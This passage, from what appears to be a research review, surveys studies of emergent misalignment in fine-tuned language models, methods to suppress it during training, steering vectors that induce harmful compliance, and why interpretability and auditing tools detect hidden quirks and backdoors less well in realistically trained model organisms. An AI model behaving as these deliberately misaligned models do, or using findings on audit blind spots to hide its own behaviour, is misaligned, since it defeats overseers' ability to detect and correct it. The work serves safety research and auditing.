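Subtracting the direction during training made things worse in every seed at both model sizes. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts bad medical advice best when its activation along the direction is 5, and the activation starts at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until they add 4. If the experimenter subtracts 3 throughout training, the weights have to add 7 to reach 5. When the subtraction stops, the activation rises to 8.

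Preventive steering, proposed in the persona-vector work, adds the misalignment direction to a model's activations during training, so that the weights need to shift less in that direction and the finished model is less misaligned once the steering is removed. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested it on four harmful datasets and found that adding an evil vector during training was very effective against emergent misalignment and kept replies coherent. But it also made the models worse at learning the narrow behaviour in the data, and in reinforcement learning it could stop them from learning the task at all. Instead of steering, the best method in their comparison mixed in ordinary examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, which requires access to output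 probabilities but not activations.

Drake and Eberstadt also steered the model towards the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code. The rate was 0.50%, the same as without steering. They take this as evidence that misalignment after full fine-tuning involves more than movement along one line. That may be true, but the toy arithmetic predicts the same result, because training doesn't have to change the weights to produce a push that the experimenter already supplies.

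### Concept-ablation fine-tuning and latent blocking

Other researchers have had success removing a direction during training. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept-ablation fine-tuning*, in which researchers find directions linked to an unwanted concept, project them out of the activations at every training step, and then test the finished model without the projection. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Schreiber and Goldstein object that someone has to interpret the candidate directions again for every model.

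Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version that needs no such search. They projected out only their own misalignment direction while training rank-32 adapters on insecure code. Over three seeds, 0.8% to 1.6% of replies were misaligned, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% when they projected out a random direction. In the one seed where they compared coding skill, the model still wrote insecure code nearly as often.

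They attribute the opposite results to differences between the datasets. In their view, the misalignment direction is a shortcut the model can do without when learning insecure code, so blocking it forces a narrower solution. For bad medical advice, the direction is part of the solution, so training restores it. But the experiments also used different interventions. Subtracting a fixed amount along the direction lets the model compensate by adding more. Projection removes whatever the weights write along the direction at those layers, so the model can't compensate this way. The comparison lacks a test of projection during training on bad medical advice.

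Something close to it exists. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice while penalising 20 sparse-autoencoder latents that they had found could cause and repair misalignment. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's activity in the model being trained, z₀ its activity in a frozen copy of the parent, and λ the strength of the penalty. If the parent's activity is 2, a rise to 5 costs 9λ and a fall to 1 costs nothing. Overshooting therefore makes the penalty worse, whereas in the steering experiment it was the way to win.

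With the financial advice data, the strongest penalty cut misaligned replies from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of replies were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one gave a similar cut without that incoherence. The same 20 latents also worked on other data. A somewhat weaker penalty on them reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six datasets, and the models still gave the bad advice they had been trained to give. Penalising random latents had no such effect. Suppressing misalignment from the inside can therefore work even when the training data is openly harmful, and the method of suppression probably explains at least part of the Oxford result, though the two studies also differ in model and training method.

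When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. Copying the parent model's activations into the penalised layer while the model wrote its replies removed the misalignment. The signal was therefore passing through that layer along directions that the 20 latents did not cover. A new search of that layer found more latents that could steer the model, and penalising both sets kept the rate of misalignment lower.

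A change to the training prompts worked even better on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt added a note to the examples that presented the flawed code as a legitimate security exercise, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. The misalignment rate in the instruct model fell from about 5% to zero in all three seeds. Anyone with fine-tuning access could do this. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code presented as educational can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data.

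Rao and colleagues found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to repair a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B, and that the repaired model then resisted further bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the repaired model again.

### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt propose that two things determine whether a dataset makes a model broadly misaligned. The first is *representational distance*, which is how far the natural solution to the training task lies from the model's existing representation of malice. The second is *capacity*, which is how freely the training method can change the model.

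On this account, insecure code is only distantly related to malice. A small adapter cannot easily build a separate mechanism for writing flawed code, so it strengthens the malicious persona, which helps a little with the task. Full fine-tuning can build a separate mechanism, so it does not strengthen the persona. Bad medical advice is closely related to malice, so learning it produces broad misalignment whatever the training method.

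The most direct evidence comes from the training loss. Before any fine-tuning, steering the instruct model towards the misalignment direction lowered its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on the code, the slope was −0.004, so steering had almost no effect on the loss. The slopes were larger in magnitude for the models fully fine-tuned on advice, at 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for finance and 0.150 for medicine. The models' misalignment rates follow the same order.

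That is suggestive, but four items have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into the right order by luck. The slope for *secure* code before training was also −0.37, yet training on secure code did not misalign any model. Drake and Eberstadt hope to use the slopes to screen for risk, but the slopes that match the ranking come from models that have finished training, and by then a developer could ask the model the eight questions directly.

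The researchers also tested two rival explanations. One was that full fine-tuning makes the model malicious early on and corrects it later. They checked eight points during training on insecure code and never found more than 0.75% misaligned replies, even at step 11, when the model still answered mostly in prose. The other was that full fine-tuning avoids misalignment by moving the weights too far. When they penalised large weight changes, misalignment stayed at about 1% or less. This result is weak because the two stronger penalties also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, leaving only the mildest as a test.

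The account correctly predicted that LoRA on bad medical advice would cause broad misalignment, but this was easy to predict because the 2025 model organisms had used adapters on the same data. GPT-4o is harder to explain, since OpenAI's fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may lie closer to malice in that model, but they cannot check this. When they tried to measure distance directly in Qwen, the results barely separated code from medicine, with a 95% interval from 0.0002 to 0.036. Without a better measure, "distance" can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

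In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on harmful answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task, which suggests that distance may depend more on task than on subject. It spread easily between tutoring and advice, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

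They then built an artificial world where they could set exactly how similar subjects and tasks were. Prompts were random walks through a network of abstract steps, and a task was a rule for picking which steps to repeat in the answer. Each task had two valid rules, one of which counted as misaligned. In a small model trained from scratch, the misaligned rule again spread more through similarity of task than of subject, and it spread furthest from the tasks the model had learned best.

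This fits the difference between code and medicine rather well, because most of the eight standard questions ask for opinions or advice, which is much closer to answering a health question than to writing a database query. But it can't explain why medical advice misaligned Qwen more than sports advice did, since both are advice. Askin and colleagues studied only behaviour, so nobody yet knows whether tasks that share misalignment also share a direction.

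### Transfer between model families

Drake and Eberstadt's findings about directions all come from Qwen2.5. They tried one other model family, training Gemma-2-27B with LoRA. This roughly doubled how often the model wrote insecure code, but the rise in misaligned replies, from 0.5% to 1.7%, was borderline.

In June 2026, Syed reported a direction that separated "aligned" from "misaligned" activations with 99.6% accuracy in four families of small models (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3, with 1 to 3 billion weights). Syed fine-tuned each model on insecure code, ran 115 prompts through the original and fine-tuned versions, and computed the direction as the difference between the two versions' mean activations at the last prompt token.

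This test groups activations by the model that produced them, regardless of what either model would have replied. An accuracy of 99.6% means that the direction distinguished the fine-tuned model from its parent in 229 of 230 cases, on the same prompts used to derive the direction. Almost any fine-tuning that noticeably changes a model might make that possible. As a control, Syed trained a Qwen adapter on secure code and got an accuracy of exactly 50% and an effect size of zero. This is the right control, but the result is suspicious because training on thousands of examples normally shifts activations somewhat, as secure code did in the Oxford experiments. The control adapter may have barely changed the model.

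Syed measured stray code and references to insecure programming, not malice. A pattern-matching program counted the replies that contained either. The original models gave such replies to 4 of the 115 prompts, and the fine-tuned models to between 43 and 76. Drake and Eberstadt did not count these replies as misaligned. A model that answers a question about power with a Python function is faulty, but it may have no ill intent to detect.

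Within each model, the direction did control this behaviour. Subtracting it cut the count from 83 to 32 in the fine-tuned Llama and from 55 to 17 in the fine-tuned Ministral. Random directions of the same length had a much smaller effect in three of the four families. In Gemma, the effect depended on which random direction Syed drew.

Syed fitted a linear map between two models' activations on the same prompts to carry a direction from one family to the other. In six of the twelve pairings, the transferred direction reduced the number of replies with stray code, by between 13 and 46. Qwen's direction, for example, brought Llama's count from 79 to 33, close to the 32 reached with Llama's own direction. But in all six cases, a random direction achieved at least half of the reduction, which weakens the evidence for a universal misalignment direction. The target models seem to stop producing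 stray code when almost anything disturbs their last layer.

Finding a new direction in each model is more reliable. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on insecure code. They then steered each original model by adding the difference between the fine-tuned version's average activations and its own. On the StrongREJECT set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-32B gave coherent harmful answers to 1.6% before any change, 21.7% after fine-tuning and 57.5% with steering. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 2.2%, 0.6% and 20.5%. Steering produced a higher rate than fine-tuning in all six models, and vectors from secure code had no comparable effect.

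In Qwen3.5-27B, the misalignment rate rose from 0.3% at a steering strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, by which point the model was producing gibberish. Steering worked best at layers 22 to 25 of 64. Projecting the vectors onto about ten dimensions kept nearly the whole effect, so a single direction did not quite capture it.

Cao and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but their test measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, while the standard questions are harmless and test whether it volunteers something harmful. The two tests can give different results. Rao and colleagues' misaligned Qwen models gave many malicious answers to the standard questions but showed no strong signal on StrongREJECT. The steering vectors may therefore work largely by weakening refusals.

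## How the training recipe changes what interpretability tools find, October 2025 to October 2026

Drake and Eberstadt's re-tests showed that the training method can determine whether a model becomes misaligned. It can also determine how easily a tool finds a behaviour the model is known to have. Anthropic's team suspected in 2024 that this was true of its own sleeper agents, and the white-box tools in AuditBench helped with some training methods but not others. Between October 2025 and October 2026, three groups studied this effect directly. Their results mostly weaken the case that hidden behaviours are easy to read from activations.

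### The Activation Difference Lens

A model fine-tuned on a narrow subject often carries traces of that subject even while it processes text about something else. Julian Minder and colleagues measured these traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through the original and the fine-tuned model and recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens of each text. For each token position j, they computed

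δ̄ⱼ = average over the texts of (h_ft,ⱼ − h_orig,ⱼ)

where h_ft and h_orig are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Suppose there are only two texts, and the original model's activations at the third token are (1, 4) and (6, 2). If the fine-tuned model's are (3, 4.5) and (8, 1.5), the differences are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and their average is (2, 0). Changes that depend on the text cancel out. What remains is a constant push that fine-tuning has added to everything.

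A tool called Patchscope turns this vector, δ̄, into words. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that pairs several words with themselves (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends with a question mark. They overwrite the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄. Because the prompt repeats each word, the model's next token tends to be a word that the vector resembles. The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model by adding δ̄ at every token while it answers 20 everyday requests. They use the largest strength that keeps the replies coherent.

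One example is Qwen2.5-7B trained on the risky financial advice from the 2025 model organisms. With Patchscope, the most likely token was "stocks", followed by "these", "options", "investments" and "high". Under steering, a request for a joke produced a reply about high-growth stocks. From this evidence and a few questions to the models, an auditing agent concluded that the training data promoted speculative investing and that the model favoured extreme risks outside finance too. The agent got the top grade, 5 out of 5.

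The full test covered 33 organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on the bad medical, financial or sports advice, six were Taboo models, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. GPT-5 was the auditor. A separate model graded GPT-5's description of each organism's training goal from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 or more required specific details.

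| Auditor | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The auditor with the lens therefore named the subject more than twice as often and got the details about 30 times as often. The second ratio is imprecise because the chat-only rate is close to zero, but the gap is large. A weaker auditor, GPT-5 Chat, benefited even more, reaching grade 2 for 97% of organisms with the lens and 12% without it. Agents in AuditBench often failed to use what their tools returned, whereas a list of words like "stocks" and "investments" takes little skill to interpret.

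The chat-only auditor could question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and received ordinary replies to the same 20 requests. It could not prefill replies or have the models continue raw text, which were the best techniques in AuditBench once an agent used them at scale. The comparison therefore shows a large advantage over conversation and a smaller one over the full range of black-box techniques.

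### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss slightly by making cake-related words more likely in every context. This bias doesn't raise the loss during training, because none of the documents are about anything else.

They tested this by removing the push and measuring the loss. Let P be the projection onto the line along δ̄:

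P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / |δ̄|²

At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

P h_orig + (I − P) h_ft

which takes the component along δ̄ from the original model and everything else from the fine-tuned one. In the example above, δ̄ lies along the first entry. The fine-tuned activation (3, 4.5) therefore becomes (1, 4.5), with the 1 coming from the original model.

This raised the loss on the training documents in all three small models tested, so the push had helped them predict that data. On ordinary text, the same change lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected under the overfitting explanation. It raised the loss slightly in Gemma, but so did swapping in the original model's values along unrelated directions. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that almost any such swap disrupted them.

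The explanation also suggests that mixing in texts where the habit would be wrong should weaken the traces. The team kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no auditor averaged above grade 2. But some models then learned the false facts less well, especially Llama, whose traces had already vanished with 4,000 samples. Training on fewer documents involved the same trade-off. Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA. Projecting out δ̄ during training, as in concept-ablation fine-tuning, helped only modestly.

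In a smaller experiment on emergent misalignment, Minder's team retrained models on the three kinds of bad advice, with and without ordinary chat data mixed in. The models trained on mixed data had weaker traces, although an auditor with the lens still did better than one with 50 questions and no lens. These models were still misaligned. The rate of misalignment depended much more on the subject of the advice (highest for finance, lowest for medicine) than on the mixing. So the readable trace and the misalignment are at least partly separate, and weakening one may not remove the other.

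The researchers also applied the lens to the ordinary training that turns a base model into a chat model, and found little or no trace. They then compared a base model with a chat model that had been further trained on a false fact, so the difference included both stages of training. The auditor identified the false fact about as well as before. The short, narrow training at the end had left a clearer trace than all the chat training before it. This makes narrowly trained model organisms a poor stand-in for a fault that arises in a company's normal post-training, which mixes many kinds of data.

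### The Model Organism Lottery

Mixing data can weaken a behaviour as well as its trace, so detection may drop only because the behaviour is weaker. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, addressed this by building models that show the same behaviour about equally often but learned it in different ways. AuditBench had also varied the training method, but without matching the strength of the behaviour.

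They used three harmless quirks. One model family gives false advice about baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer. Another favours Italian dishes when discussing food, and the third brings up submarines when discussing the military. The base models were Gemma 3 1B and OLMo2-1B, whose developers have published its entire training pipeline and data.

The researchers trained each quirk into a model by seven methods. Six start from a finished chat model, as is usual for model organisms. These six use example conversations, synthetic documents or *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO trains on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. The seventh method, *integrated* DPO, repeats OLMo's own preference training with a small part of the data altered. For the Italian-food model,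 the researchers rewrote the preferred replies in about 1.2% of the 378,301 pairs to include Italian food. The model then learns the quirk along with everything else this stage teaches, which is closer to how a real model might acquire an accidental flaw.

The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each quirk matched. The cake models gave false advice in roughly 30% of relevant replies, the Italian-food models showed their preference in 9% to 15%, and the submarine models mentioned submarines in 64% to 81%. The unmodified OLMo mentions submarines in 21% of its replies about the military. The team also tested whether a language model could guess the quirks from ordinary replies to unrelated prompts. It often could for the submarine models trained on documents, so the team left those models out of the main results.

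This produced 61 organisms. The researchers then made 96 more, called *distilled* students, by training clean models on the replies of teacher models. The teachers were the earlier organisms and models that were only instructed to show the quirk. Every student had a different base model from its teacher, because a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them, as the cat-loving model did.

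### What the tools found

The main test used activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers ran each organism and a reference model on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and gave the oracle the differences in activations. A second language model read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what fine-tuning had changed. The table shows how often the guess was right.

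| How the model acquired its quirk | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Distillation from document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Distillation from teachers given DPO after chat training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from integrated-DPO teachers | 4.8% |

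The students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did, so a weaker behaviour doesn't explain the gap. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the model. Students learn instead from replies that a working chat model wrote in its normal style. Distillation also takes little compute. An integrated run took about four hours on four H100 processors, while fine-tuning a finished model took about half an hour on a single A100.

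However, the oracles often succeeded on students of teachers that had only been instructed. Those teachers had shown their quirks in unrelated conversations, and some of the students did too, which probably made the students easier to detect.

Logit lens results were even more erratic. The researchers applied the lens to the activation differences, had a judge mark which of the top 100 tokens related to the quirk, and added up the probabilities of the marked tokens. These are the scores for the OLMo submarine models at the last two of the 16 layers.

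| Training method | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed data | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the logit lens scored 20 times higher on the model trained only on quirky conversations than on the integrated one. One layer earlier, its score on the first model was the lowest of the five. All five models mention submarines in 75% to 81% of their replies about the military. A researcher who tested the logit lens on only one of these models, at one layer, could find it excellent or useless depending on which model and layer they chose.

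Integrated DPO usually gave the lowest or second-lowest score with oracles and steering for both base models, OLMo and Gemma. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods varied with the quirk and the base model. When the team rebuilt some submarine models with fully synthetic data, the logit lens and steering generally revealed less about them than about the originals. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference in the cake models, the only ones the team retrained with different orderings. However, those models were hard to read in every version, which left little room for variation.

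Sparse autoencoders gave almost no usable signal. The researchers applied a published autoencoder with 16,384 latents to 12 Gemma models, using 50 general prompts, and counted how many of the latents strengthened by fine-tuning were relevant to the quirk. To estimate how many would look relevant by chance, they had the judge for one quirk score models with the other quirk. Only one of the 12 models scored above this noise level, at 0.062 against 0.057, and even that result is doubtful because each noise estimate relied on only seven control scores. An autoencoder with more latents, or one trained partly on the fine-tuned models' activations, might have done better.

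These results can be read less pessimistically, because the tests measure whether a tool can find a quirk while the model is doing something unrelated. A model that mentions submarines only in military discussions has no need to represent them when it writes a bedtime story. If it has learned to limit the quirk to those discussions, there may be nothing to find in the story, and the tools may score higher on other models because those models learned the quirk less precisely and represent it even in unrelated contexts. When the researchers gave the Gemma submarine models prompts about military topics, the autoencoder's relevant latents rose above the noise in all five models tested. Cywiński and colleagues had similarly found that secrets were easier to read when the model needed them for its answer. An auditor still has to guess the subject first, and the tools help less with that guess when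 the organisms are more realistic.

Most of the better scores also depended on having a reference model to subtract, and the oracles and the logit lens generally did worse without one. A company could keep its model's earlier checkpoints for this purpose. But if a flaw developed gradually over months of training, it isn't obvious which checkpoint would count as clean.

### Does mixing in other data help?

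The two studies had conflicting results on unrelated data. It reliably weakened the traces in Minder's experiments. In the Lottery, an equal amount of it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the teams matched their models differently. Minder's team held the number of quirk documents fixed, so a mixed model could end up with a weaker belief as well as a weaker trace. Szablewski's team trained until the behaviour was equally strong, which often took more data. For example, the mixed DPO version of the OLMo cake model was trained on about 13,500 examples, and the unmixed version on about 2,700. Half of the mixed version's examples were unrelated, but it still had more than twice as much quirk data, which could well restore the trace that mixing was supposed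 to remove. The teams also used different tools and different unrelated data, and about 36% of the dataset used for most of the Lottery's mixing were duplicates, so the disagreement may have several causes.

### Criteria for a realistic organism

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three requirements for a good model organism. It should show the intended behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep its general abilities, which they measure with a test of knowledge (MMLU) and a test of conversation (MT-Bench). Its output should also look natural, which they test by checking whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original model's and whether the Activation Difference Lens reveals the training goal.

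Many organisms fail the second and third requirements. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested 80 models from Pando, a suite of small models trained to follow a planted decision rule. On average, these models scored 86% of the original model's level in conversation and 47% in natural reasoning. Their builders had trained them to reply with a single "yes" or "no", and some had almost lost the ability to say anything else. An auditor who asks such a model to explain itself gets no explanation, so black-box methods look worse than they would on an undamaged model. When the team used DPO to retrain models on the same rules, most of the damage disappeared.

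The damage seems to affect white-box tools too. In Pando, the logit lens improved most at finding the rule in the models whose knowledge and conversation scores recovered most. The lens had been nearly worthless in the original Pando tests, possibly in part because the models were damaged. Across 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models, the lens's success correlated with the knowledge score at 0.76 and with the conversation score at 0.61.

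This result complicates the Lottery's finding that the most realistic training method produced models that were harder to read. Here, the models most like the original were easier to read, at least with the logit lens. Both findings can be true, because a realistic method does not necessarily preserve more ability than other methods. But 19 models with three quirks are a small sample, and the quirks themselves could explain some of the correlation. For instance, the submarine models needed far fewer training examples than the cake models, so they may have kept more of their abilities, and their quirk is also the easiest to read with the lens.

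To test whether the pattern held for a more realistic fault, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions. One version leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. The training data also included matched cases without the trigger, with the ordinary answer as the correct one. An auditing agent then examined 163 models that had acquired the bias.

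The pattern did not hold consistently. A tool related to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in race-bias models with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), but less in gender-bias models with better conversation skills (−0.40). The white-box tools helped the auditor with the race bias, but steering towards honesty made its findings about the age bias slightly worse. Without white-box tools, the auditor's success depended largely on whether the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

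Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, and advise against adding chat data by default. Adding chat data made their medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After training with one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning texts used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The models trained without chat data already scored at least 0.989 out of 1 for natural activations, so there was nothing to repair. Narrow fine-tuning therefore doesn't always leave the traces that Minder's team found. The matched cases may have helped prevent them, because a model that always leaned towards the bias would have answered those cases wrongly.

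Their last recommendation is to move the finished model part of the way back to the original by averaging the weights:

W = (1 − q) W_orig + q W_ft

With q = 0.8, a weight that training had moved from 2.0 to 2.5 becomes 2.4. For one of the age-bias models, q = 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same, and accuracy on general medical questions recovered as q fell. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to count. For a LoRA adapter, the same operation only requires lowering the scaling factor, so it takes almost no effort to try.

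These criteria measure similarity to the original model, which is only a stand-in for realism. A model that became deceptive during a company's own training might differ from its predecessor in many ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace also acknowledge that builders could over-optimise for these scores, and that the correlations they report do not show that better scores cause different audit results.

### How much of the earlier work is in doubt

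The Lottery tested harmless quirks in models with about a billion weights, which are too small for behaviour such as planned deception. Quirks in a larger model might be harder to detect, or easier if the model represents them more clearly. Only Minder's team studied emergent misalignment, using models that others had built and a few that it retrained.

Within those limits, the work casts most doubt on claims that hidden behaviour is easy to detect. The doubt is greatest for methods that subtract a parent model's activations, because the difference includes whatever the fine-tuning data had in common, harmful or not. This applies to Syed's 99.6% accuracy at separating fine-tuned models from their parents and to Kumar's backdoor latent, which came from an autoencoder trained on such differences. It doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's defection probes, which do not subtract a parent's activations,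 and the Lottery did not include linear probes or backdoors. Running a probe on a sleeper agent made by integrated training or distillation would help settle whether the defection probes' strong signal came from the training recipe.

Steering results are more reliable, particularly those from models without harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI steered the original GPT-4o with its toxic persona latent, and Nadaf extracted directions from an unmodified Qwen model by prompting. Neither model had been trained on the bad advice, so the advice could not have left a trace in it. In both cases the model turned malicious across a range of subjects, which a trace of car repair or medicine would not explain. A steering vector computed as the difference between two models is less reliable, since it may mix the cause of the misbehaviour with the subject of the training data.

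Ablation in a fine-tuned model is an intermediate case. Minder's team showed that removing a trace left by fine-tuning makes a model worse at its training task, so an ablation could reduce harmful answers partly by disrupting what the model had learned about the subject. This might help explain why Drake and Eberstadt could not repair the medical model by removing a direction taken from the insecure-code model. Comparisons with random directions can't rule out this explanation, just as random adapters were a weak control for Nadaf's shared direction. A direction taken from a model trained on good medical advice would be a better control.

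It would also help to produce emergent misalignment with several recipes, match the models on how often they misbehave, and repeat the ablations on each. Szablewski and colleagues have released their models, data and training code, which provide much of what such a study would need.
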